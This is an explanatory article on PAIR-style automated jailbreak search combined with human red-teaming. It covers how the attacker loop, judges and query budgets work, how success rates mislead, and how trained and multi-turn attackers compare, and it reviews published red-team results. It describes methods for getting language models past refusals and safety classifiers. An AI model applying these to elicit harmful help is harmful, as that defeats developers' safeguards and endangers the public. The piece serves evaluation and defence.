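# What PAIR-style jailbreak search and limited human red-teaming can show about a model's robustness

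## What the combined test is and what its pass claims

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developer wants it to refuse. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone commit fraud, write malicious software or build a weapon. Developers therefore train their models to refuse requests for such help, and people who want it anyway look for inputs that get around the training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, notes that many leading models now resist most older jailbreaks, but that attackers keep finding new ones.

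Developers and outside evaluators look for jailbreaks, usually before a release, in a process called red-teaming. A common design combines an automated search, in which one language model writes and revises attack prompts against another, with a fixed amount of work by human testers. When little turns up, the testers often report "no systematic failures", which can mean several quite different things.

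### The terms

The target is the model or product that receives the attack prompts, plus any safeguards the testers leave switched on. A safeguard is anything meant to stop the system from giving harmful help. Refusal training changes the model itself, while classifiers are separate programs that read prompts or replies and block what looks harmful. Monitoring means watching how people use the system so that the developer can cut off those who misuse it. A test result applies only to the combination of model and safeguards tested. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of work at Microsoft, points out that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks.

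A behaviour is one harmful request that the testers try to get the target to fulfil. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely used public list of 100 behaviours, in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. A little over half are new, and the rest come from earlier collections. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, so that testers can spot a model that scores well merely by refusing everything.

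The choice of list matters because a model can be scored as unsafe for answering harmless prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed the 160 supposedly harmful prompts in another published list and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that a full answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the list's ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

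The judge decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. It may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Formally, it is a function that takes a prompt P and the target's response R and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The attacker tries to find a P for which the judge returns 1. The judge's verdicts, which testers count, stand in for the standard they care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply violates the developer's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from this standard.

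These verdicts give the attack success rate, the share of behaviours on which the judge found that an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name is misleading, because the rate usually measures the share of goals the attacker reached and leaves out failed attempts. If testers send dozens of prompts for one behaviour and a single one works, that behaviour counts as a success, so more attempts raise the rate even when the attack itself is no better. The same researchers sent the 160 prompts, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They drew 50 replies to each prompt at a very random setting and counted a prompt as successful if any reply satisfied the judge, which gave a rate of 83%. The group that had published the list reported 31% for the same model with one reply per prompt. The two groups used different judges, and the harmless prompts inflate both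 figures, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of extra attempts. Still, an attack success rate is nearly uninterpretable without the number of attempts behind it.

### Why testers pair a search with people

Cost is the plainest reason. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* because writing jailbreaks by hand takes creativity and a great deal of labour. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each failure. Against Vicuna, an open model of that time, it took 34 seconds on average to find a successful jailbreak and cost under three cents. Those figures are unlikely to hold for a well-defended model in 2026, but the search is still much faster and cheaper than a day of a specialist's work. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming,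 adds that the expense of human work limits both the number and the variety of test cases.

Testers can also repeat a search on the next version of a model with the same list and settings. They can run it many times on one version too, which matters because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues give this as a reason to automate, because testing at scale lets a team estimate how likely a particular failure is. Purely manual testing had already become impractical for them as Microsoft's AI products grew in number and scope, so they built PyRIT, a toolkit that offers PAIR as one of its ready-made attacks.

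Human testers add range and judgement that the search lacks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated methods had typically either repeated known attack strategies or produced new ones that did not work, whereas people could help to find a wider range of problems. Human testers also decide what is worth looking for. In one of the Microsoft cases, testers tried a variety of techniques on a model that accepts both pictures and text, and found its image input much easier to break than its text input. A search that writes only text could not have found this. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found model judges adequate for simple matters such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, where the team turned to specialists.

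The human and automated halves of the combined test can't be added into a single amount of testing, because an hour of a tester's time doesn't convert to a fixed number of queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons why human and automated attacks are hard to compare: human attackers range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, and an automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts, each at a very different cost. Even a one-line summary of the combined test therefore has to cover both the human and the automated testing.

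### An invented test

The following test and its results are invented. A developer is about to release a chatbot with its usual safeguards switched on. Testers run a PAIR-style search over 100 behaviours, allowing at most 90 queries (prompts to the target chatbot) for each. Five people then spend eight hours each trying to jailbreak the same chatbot by hand.

The search gets a harmful reply on two behaviours, but neither attack produces one again when the testers repeat it. The five people find nothing. The testers report "no systematic failures".

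The size of the search is realistic, since Chao and colleagues used 100 behaviours and up to 90 queries for each in their 2023 experiments with PAIR. The human red-teaming takes a small team one working day.

### Four meanings of "no systematic failures"

In the invented test, the judge accepted two replies from the PAIR search as jailbreaks, and only the human red-teaming found none. A hurried reader will miss this and take the phrase to mean that the whole test found nothing. Evaluators sometimes call a result clean when a test found no failure of the kind it was meant to count. The phrase leaves open what the testers meant to count, so we can't tell from it whether the invented result is clean.

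It could instead mean that nothing recurred. This fits the record better, but much depends on how the testers repeated the attacks. Sending the identical prompt again checks whether that wording works reliably. Rerunning the whole search checks whether the attacker model can elicit the same behaviour again by any route. A harmful reply that appears once and then vanishes may be a mistake by the judge. It may also be a real failure that the model produces on a small share of tries, which a few repetitions will usually miss. The difference matters because an attacker who can keep resending a prompt needs it to work only once. In resampling experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, prompts with only a slight chance of success on any single try contributed heavily to the success rate when many tries were allowed.

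The phrase might also mean that no single attack worked across many behaviours. Breaking two behaviours out of 100 gives little indication of this, though it looks narrow, because a PAIR-style search writes separate prompts for each behaviour. To find out whether either successful prompt works more widely, the testers would have to adapt both to the rest of the list. The concern is a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. For comparison, the 2023 experiments by Chao and colleagues included something close to this, ten popular human-written templates into which a user can put any request. On average, a template broke Vicuna on 56% of the behaviours and Llama 2 on 0%. Most people would call the failure on Vicuna systematic, because one template worked on many requests. A count of behaviours broken by separate prompts would not reveal that kind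 of failure.

The most ambitious meaning of a pass is that the model is robust. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attempts to cause harm. That covers attacks that nobody tried and requests that were not on the list. A comparison with medicine from Chouldechova and colleagues helps show how far this claim goes beyond the test results. Suppose that in a trial 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures describe the people in the trial. Expecting the same of other patients is an inference that needs statistical support. Calling the new drug better is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right thing to measure, given side effects and price.

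The invented test has the same steps. Its result, "two behaviours of 100, neither repeated", is an observation, and "other harmful requests would fare about as well" is an inference from it. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers who make such inferences to state what counts as a harmful reply, which population of requests the behaviours represent, and what resources and information the attacker has. Calling the model "robust" is an evaluation that depends on all of these, and the testers in the example have stated none of them. The result may also become outdated, because red-teaming captures risks at a specific moment, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the model may change afterwards.

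### "Systematic" needs a threshold

Readers can't tell which of these claims the testers are making until the testers define "systematic" with numbers. A usable definition requires that a failure recur when testers repeat the attempt, and that it extend across behaviours or across rewordings of the same request. The testers need to specify how many times to repeat the attempt, how many of the replies must be harmful, how many behaviours the failure must cover, and whether the same prompt must work on all of them. Reasonable teams might adopt different rules, and those rules give different verdicts on the invented record.

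| A failure is systematic if... | Verdict on the invented test |
|---|---|
| the search gets harmful replies on two or more behaviours | Systematic failure |
| the search gets harmful replies on more than five behaviours | No systematic failure |
| a harmful reply comes back when testers repeat the attack | No systematic failure, for however many repetitions they made |
| one attack works on at least half of the behaviours in a category | Unknown, as the testers recorded no such trial |

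The team has to set the threshold before the test, because a team that picks its rule after seeing the two harmful replies can always pick one that it passes. There is no outside convention to use instead. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that current methods lack a standard definition of success, and *JailbreakBench* found no standard definition even of a valid jailbreak.

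Ordinary software testing is a less helpful guide than its vocabulary suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues remark that a conventional security flaw is usually reproducible and explainable. When a language model gives a harmful reply, testers may not know how likely the same prompt, or a near variant, is to produce another one, and they have little insight into why the prompt worked. A programmer who calls a bug systematic has normally seen it recur and can say what triggers it. The testers in the example have seen two events they can't explain and have decided to stop repeating them.

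Even with the threshold settled, a clean result can support different conclusions. It may put an upper bound on how often the model fails, which Kaur (2026) treats as calculable in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Or it may indicate a minimum cost for an attacker, in line with Bullwinkel and colleagues' argument that security work aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth. A more sceptical view, close to the advice on testing defences in Chao and colleagues' *JailbreakBench*, is that the result shows little unless the attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker revised it in response to the target's replies or designed it against the target's particular safeguards.

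## How PAIR searches for jailbreaks

PAIR is an adaptive attack that only needs to send prompts and read the target's responses, so testers can run the same search against almost any chatbot. Chao and colleagues designed it as an alternative to GCG, an earlier automated attack that optimises strings of characters and often produces gibberish. GCG needs the model's weights, and in their comparison it had a budget of about 256,000 queries per behaviour. PAIR writes ordinary sentences and, when it succeeds, usually does so within a few dozen queries.

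### One stream, round by round

The testers give the attacker model one behaviour and a set of standing instructions. These explain the task and encourage a general style of persuasion, with a few examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, with a short note on how it improves on earlier ones.
2. The target receives the prompt and replies.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply 1 or 0.
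4. After a 1, the search stops and returns the prompt. After a 0, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation, and the next round begins.

The attacker model samples each new prompt based on its whole conversation so far, while the target samples its reply based on that prompt alone. Each prompt therefore reaches the target as the opening message of a new chat, so a string of suspicious requests can't make the target more likely to refuse the next one. The search also can't find jailbreaks that work only because of something the target said earlier in the same chat.

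Some later versions use a judge that gives graded scores. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) describes one in which the loop continues until the score reaches 10 or the rounds run out. A partly harmful reply might end the search under a lenient yes-or-no judge, but here it would only inform the next prompt. The two versions can therefore produce different success rates for the same pair of models.

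### Streams and rounds

Each such conversation is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with its own history and at most K rounds, so a campaign on one behaviour sends the target at most N × K prompts. The default is 30 streams of 3 rounds, which gives the 90-query limit used in the invented test.

Chao and colleagues found wide, shallow searches more effective than narrow, deep ones, such as splitting the same 90 queries into 3 streams of 30 rounds. When they let streams run to 12 rounds against Vicuna, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, and each further round produced fewer. Success fell beyond 50 rounds because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

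With three rounds, a stream can revise its opening prompt only twice. Much of PAIR's strength under the default settings therefore comes from starting afresh many times, and less from the refinement it is named for. The 30 fresh starts are also less varied than they might seem, because the attacker's instructions come in only three versions, each with its own style of persuasion. One version found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. If a target resists that style, most of the budget may go to styles that contributed little even against Vicuna, an easy target.

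### Results in 2024 and in 2026

The original results, in the paper's July 2024 revision, cover seven target models and JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, then a leading open model. The judge was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier that the team chose because it rarely misclassified harmless replies as jailbreaks.

| Target | Behaviours broken | Average queries per success |
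|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none |

The last column covers only the behaviours on which the search succeeded, and the "twenty queries" in the paper's title also refers to successful searches. The search failed against GPT-4 on 52 behaviours and used all 90 queries on each, which brings the average over the whole list to about 58.

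Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores don't measure the robustness of current ones. Franco (2026) reports more recent figures in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a white paper from an Italian research institute. He ran PAIR against two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 8 streams of up to 12 rounds, or 96 queries at most. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if four of five judge models rated it harmful. PAIR succeeded in 333 of 4,346 attempts against Opus 4.8 (7.7%) and 177 of 3,766 against Fable 5 (4.7%).

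The two runs covered different parts of Franco's list of requests, and neither covered all of it, so the gap between the two models means little. Franco also used a toolkit from his own laboratory, and nobody checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. Still, a search of about the original size got harmful replies from well-defended models in 2026, though at a rate far below the 48% that PAIR reached on GPT-4.

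### What can produce a zero

The original table reports a 0% success rate for PAIR against Claude 2.1. Every search ran to its limit, and none of the 9,000 prompts succeeded. But all of them came from one attacker model under one budget, and the testers cut off every reply at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. Chao and colleagues listed the result among PAIR's limitations and did not treat it as proof of robustness. They suggested that strongly trained targets might need more manual work, including changes to the attacker's instructions or the search settings.

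Two other tests give some independent support for the zero result. Prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna failed when the team sent them to Claude 2.1, and so did the ten human-written templates mentioned earlier. However, none of these attacks was designed for Claude.

Vicuna served as a positive control, a model known to be breakable that goes through the same test to show that the test can find failures. Its 88% jailbreak rate rules out a broken program or a judge that never returns a 1. It can't show that Mixtral was good enough to break Claude, because a search that works on an easy target may be much too weak for a hard one. A control closer to Claude in ability would be more informative.

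An attacker model with safety training may decline to write attack prompts, and every refusal wastes a query. When Chao and colleagues replaced Mixtral with GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the success rate against Vicuna fell from 88% to 69%. They suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training and its trouble keeping to the required format caused the drop. Unless someone reads the logs, such failures look like robustness in the target. Franco avoided the problem by using open models with their refusals removed as attackers.

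Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. The original PAIR tests set the target model's temperature to zero, so it gave nearly the same reply to a prompt every time. At that setting, a prompt that would elicit harmful help once in fifty tries at a higher temperature almost always scores 0. Repeated sampling like that of Chouldechova and colleagues can find such occasional failures, but a PAIR run at zero temperature doesn't test for them.

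Cutting replies off at 150 tokens could remove the harmful part before the judge sees it, because some harmful replies begin like refusals. Franco read a random sample of replies by a later model, Fable 5.1, that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then supplied what the prompt had asked for.

Franco tested without the full set of production safeguards, such as output filters and monitoring, so his success rates probably overstate what a user could get from the finished product. Tests with safeguards on can understate success rates if the search can't adapt to them. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on models without defences and ran them against SmoothLLM, a defence that queries the model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 88% to 39%,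 but 39% may well be too low because the attacker model had no chance to revise its prompts against the defence.

A safeguard can make the search stop early by leading PAIR to mistake a harmless reply for a jailbreak. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested a safeguard that answers suspected attacks with harmless decoys. PAIR ran for up to 50 rounds on each of 50 prompts, and its built-in judge recorded success on 43 prompts against Vicuna and 47 against a model with its refusals removed. Verified success on both models fell from 10% without the safeguard to 0% with it. The 0% result holds for an attacker who trusts PAIR's judge, but a person who read the decoys might well notice and keep trying. Testers can guard against early stopping by running the search to its limit and scoring every reply afterwards.

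Two runs of the same search can end differently, partly because attacker models usually run at a high temperature so that they try different things. Chao and colleagues report a success rate of 93% against Vicuna in one comparison and 88% in the main results, for what appears to be the same default setup. The variation can be larger. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a different automated search on Google's open Gemma models and ran it three times per model. The success rate stayed between 32.9% and 35.2% on Gemma 3 but ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% on Gemma 2, so a report based on a single Gemma 2 run could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run.

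Many tests nevertheless use a single run. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training models to refuse, ran PAIR once against each of three separately trained copies of a model. The paper acknowledges that the spread in its results reflects differences in training and does not measure the attack's randomness.

### How the attacker's ability changes the result

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of the attacker's role, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They paired 22 attacker models with 29 targets, making over 600 combinations, and ran PAIR and three related attacks on 50 behaviours. They removed the attackers' safety training so that attackers' refusals would not distort the comparison. A separate judge scored every reply, and a behaviour counted as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. For each pair,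 they kept the result of the most successful attack.

As a measure of general ability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target is ahead. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a straight line for each target, relating the logit of the attack success rate to δ. The median line, which leaves out a few unusual models, is

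logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

This line becomes an S-shaped curve when success is plotted as a percentage. Suppose the attacker scores 62% on the exam, about the level of the best attacker in the study. Against a target that also scores 62%, the line predicts success on 31% of behaviours. Against a target that scores 85%, it predicts 5%, or two or three behaviours out of 50. If the attacker scores 85% and the target 62%, it predicts 80%.

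The 5% would look close to a clean result, but the calculation assumes nothing special about the target's safeguards, only that the target is a typical model much more capable than its attacker. A low success rate from an outmatched attacker is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are good. The result can also go out of date even if the target never changes, because stronger open models keep appearing and anyone can use them as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

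Safety training still matters a great deal. Four early Llama models, including Llama 2 7B, against which PAIR had a 4% success rate, resisted attack far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to specific training choices. The Llama 2 models refused many requests, including some harmless ones, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. So the curve gives a rough expectation for an attacker and target of given ability, and a result is informative when the target does much better than expected against a strong attacker.

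Exam scores are a crude proxy for jailbreaking skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, which fits the idea that PAIR works by persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues extended their curve to people by assigning a human tester an exam score of 89.8%, and predicted that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve. This prediction assumes that people attack much as these programs do. The researchers note that people reuse a trick learned on one request when they attempt the next, which none of the paper's four attacks does.

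Another limitation acknowledged in the study is that if someone could train a weak model specifically to break a particular target, that model's exam score would no longer predict much.

### What a "PAIR-style suite" contains now

A PAIR-style test suite may not include PAIR itself. *DARWIN* (2026) tested a new attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, and compared it with six existing methods under a shared cap of 60 queries. The six included a close descendant of PAIR, but not PAIR.

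TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is a descendant of PAIR. A PAIR stream follows one line of revisions, while TAP branches into several candidate prompts at each step, drops the weak ones and expands the promising ones. In Franco's tests, TAP succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, slightly higher than PAIR's success rates on its partial runs. TAP's success rate against the newer Fable 5.1 was 8.8%.

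Across TAP and a one-shot persuasion attack, Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that drew a reply, the attack's success rates against the two models were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from declining to answer. An empty reply gives an attacker nothing, so TAP's lower overall success rate against Fable 5 still reflects real protection against the search as he ran it.

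No attack in the family is reliably the strongest. Panfilov and colleagues found that TAP did best overall, but when *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 for mental-health harms, PAIR had a success rate of 42% and TAP had 1.4%. *LJ-Bench* (2026) ran ten attacks on Gemini and GPT models using requests about crime, and PAIR was the most effective. A test suite that includes only one of these attacks can therefore miss failures that a similar attack would find.

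PAIR tests only opening messages, whereas multi-turn attacks hold a continuous conversation in which the target's earlier replies remain in context. In the *MHSafeEval* tests, a multi-turn method called X-Teaming reached 69% on GPT-3.5. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used a simple setup. They gave initial instructions to four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and let them talk to nine targets without further supervision. The overall success rate on 70 harmful requests was 97.14%. This matches 68 out of 70, so the figure may count requests that succeeded in at least one pairing, and it doesn't show that the average target failed 97% of the time.

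Trained attackers, more than any other development, weaken the evidence of robustness from an ordinary search that finds no jailbreaks. PAIR uses an off-the-shelf attacker model and changes only its instructions. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its conversations led the target to give harmful help. The attacker had 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and came from a 2024 family of open models.

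Eight untrained methods each made one attempt at 159 requests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. X-Teaming did best, at 6.3%, and two methods scored zero. A small attacker model trained against Astra succeeded on 38.4%. The same approach reached 53.5% on GPT-5.4 and 66.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5, rising to 91.8% and 95.6% with ten attempts per request. Testers who ran only the untrained methods on Astra would have found few successful jailbreaks, even though a much weaker model could learn to jailbreak it.

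These are the developers' results for their own attack, and the training required many exchanges with the target before the scored attempts began. An outsider might not get that far before a monitoring team noticed. Training also doesn't always work. A rival method that Feng and colleagues trained against Astra reached only 3.8%, and attackers trained on another model did poorly against all four of the well-defended targets in the study. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model broke more than a third of the requests, which the exam-based curve can't explain but Panfilov's team had allowed for as an exception.

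The behaviours tested vary as much as the attacks. Besides JailbreakBench, testers commonly use AdvBench, which has 520 requests, and HarmBench, a standard benchmark for comparing attacks, which has about 400. Few of the tests described here used all of HarmBench. Feng and colleagues used the 159 requests in one category, Panfilov and colleagues used the first 50 on the list, and the PAIR test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used only 40. With 40 requests, each additional jailbreak raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

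Public lists are also a problem because anyone can train on them. Feng and colleagues trained their attacker on 80% of AdvBench and then tested it on the whole list, where it scored 61.0% against Astra. It scored only 38.4% on HarmBench, which they had kept out of the training. Developers can also train their models to refuse the published requests, so attacks may fail on every request in a list while the model remains vulnerable to unpublished ones.

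## How limited human red-teaming is run beside the search

Unlike a standard PAIR run, human testers can go beyond the published list, continue a conversation after the first message and change tactics on a hunch. How much of this they manage depends on the conditions the team sets. In the invented test, the result "nobody found anything" would read the same whether the five testers were chemists who saw every verdict of the safeguards or office workers typing into the public website.

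### What to settle before anyone starts

The testers' skill probably matters most, and it is hard to report. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On one version, bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries without finding a strategy that worked on all the test questions. Experts outside the bounty did find such strategies for the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the large number of failed queries did not show that more skilled testers would fail too.

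The system people test depends on their access. On the public website they test the finished product, and a programming interface (API) also lets them script their attempts. If the safeguards are switched off, they test only the model's own training.

Knowledge of the safeguards can make testers far stronger than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the models' pre-release tests, describes a special API that let outside testers read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see the classifiers' labels in real time. Failures found this way may be harder for an outsider to find, but if these testers find none, that is stronger evidence of robustness than the same result from testers without such access.

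Testers who work with safeguards off can get the help that the safeguards are meant to block, so someone has to vet them and keep logs. Anthropic did neither adequately, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access. They were vetted by outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even the lower tier of threat actor in Anthropic's risk assessments. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

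Testers need some protection, because they may spend hours reading violent or otherwise disturbing material. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that its contracts with data-work platforms include wellness standards for the workers. A small team can let testers decline topics and leave most of the grading to a model, so that fewer people read the worst replies.

How testers are paid affects what they look for and how long they keep looking. Hourly pay buys a known amount of work, while a bounty pays only for success, which gives testers reason to give up on a target that looks hopeless. A bounty that nobody wins may therefore have attracted little effort.

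The team also needs a rule for success that someone other than the tester can apply. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

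The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level afterwards but not lower it. A test team could use such a scale to decide in advance which findings would rule out a clean result. It should also decide whether software bugs count, since Cunningham and colleagues learned that a fault in the surrounding infrastructure can work as a jailbreak even when the classifiers work properly.

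Finally, the team has to decide when to stop. If it stops at the first success, it learns how long one failure took to find but not how many others there are. A fixed number of hours is better for a clean result, as long as the target doesn't change. If the developer keeps patching the target during the test, the team spends many of those hours on versions that are never released.

### One protocol in detail

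The protocol used by Cunningham and colleagues largely follows that of an earlier Anthropic bounty from 2025. Testers receive API access to the defended model and try to develop one strategy that gets detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Scoring works as follows:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question, which shows how much detail to expect.
2. Language models turn these answers into a rubric for each question, a checklist of key information.
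3. The tester submits an attack, and language models check each response against its rubric.
4. A response passes if it earns at least half the unsafeguarded model's score. If that model met 20 items on the checklist, the response needs 10.
5. An attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

An attack can get past the classifiers and still make the model's answers worse, which is why the answers are compared with those of an unsafeguarded model. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. A judge that checked only whether the model complied would miss this loss.

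The maximum bounty ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns, and payments rose with the number of questions answered. For the two newest systems, the researchers paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. They also replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. Testers had little incentive to report a trick that worked on only one question, which is the kind of failure PAIR counts.

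| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the production version passed depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. The one high-risk attack against it worked on more than five of the eight questions but not on all of them, so it must have worked on six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues report that no universal jailbreak answered all eight. But they also define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and by that standard their testers seem to have found one.

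The table also does not show that the production version is stronger than the two-stage one. At the two-stage version's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would produce fewer than two high-risk finds on average, so a single find would be unsurprising even if the two versions were equally strong.

The query counts include only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter removes people who used the free access for ordinary work, whose harmless queries would have made the discovery rate look lower. It might also remove skilled testers who rarely trigger a refusal.

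Time is harder to measure. Testers reported how long each attack took to develop, and the figure for the high-risk attack on the production version was 30 hours. The total of 1,736 hours for that version was estimated from API logs divided into five-minute blocks. The logs probably miss time spent planning away from the keyboard, which testers might well include in their own estimates, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Testers also averaged 114 queries an hour over that total, or about one every half-minute, which suggests that many of the attempts counted as human involved scripts.

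### What recent system cards disclose

Developers don't always describe human effort as precisely as computing. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, combining manual work by experts with automated methods.

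OpenAI does not report how many testers took part or how many hours they worked. The month's testing would total about 140 hours if each organisation assigned one person for one day a week, and about 1,400 if each assigned two people full-time. OpenAI also changed the safeguards as findings came in, so the released version received only part of the testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tested GPT-5.6, with similar access. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix those jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, so saying that all reported jailbreaks were fixed is a much weaker claim than saying that testers found none.

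OpenAI's automated search shows the same limit. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and 0% after OpenAI added mitigations, but the 0% applies only to that attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured portion of the company's automated red-teaming. This figure excludes the computing used by the attacker models, so it can't show whether OpenAI searched less than it did for GPT-5.6. Four private organisations again took part, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI again does not disclose how many testers they used or how many hours they spent.

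The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for Astra, but OpenAI's internal searches found new ones that elicited help with developing software exploits, and the company added mitigations. Access may explain part of the difference, because much of the internal red-teaming could use Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. The outside organisations may also have tested after OpenAI had made some of the fixes.

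Anthropic divided its tests of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards among UK AISI, a bug bounty, internal red-teamers and other outside testers, and concluded that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that governments and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. That total doesn't show whether any one tester had long enough to develop a difficult attack.

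Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it has not found evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its draft scale. This statement would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak one level down.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) combines a measured rate with a general description of human work. In chat, user-written jailbreaks got a violating reply 1% or 2% of the time, depending on the configuration. Outside evaluators also red-teamed the model, with a focus on catastrophic risks. They had an early checkpoint, a saved version from before release, so their findings may not apply fully to the model that users received.

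### Three ways to join people and search

Human testers and the search can work in parallel without sharing results until both have finished. Their results are then separate evidence, and the team can learn what each method tends to miss from the failures that only the other finds. The drawback is that work may be duplicated, since a tester may spend an afternoon rediscovering a failure that the search found overnight.

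Human red-teaming and the search still share some weaknesses when they are run separately. If both use the same judge and it misses a certain kind of harmful reply, neither will report those replies. The same happens with a topic missing from the list of behaviours they both test. How much the second method adds also depends on how far people and searches find the same failures, which several studies have compared.

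Alternatively, people can go first, and the search can build on the attacks they find. With PAIR, the team could add a successful human approach to the attacker model's instructions, alongside the three persuasion styles already there. The search can then try that approach on all 100 behaviours, which would take a person days. This would also help show whether one attack works on at least half of a category, which the invented test left open.

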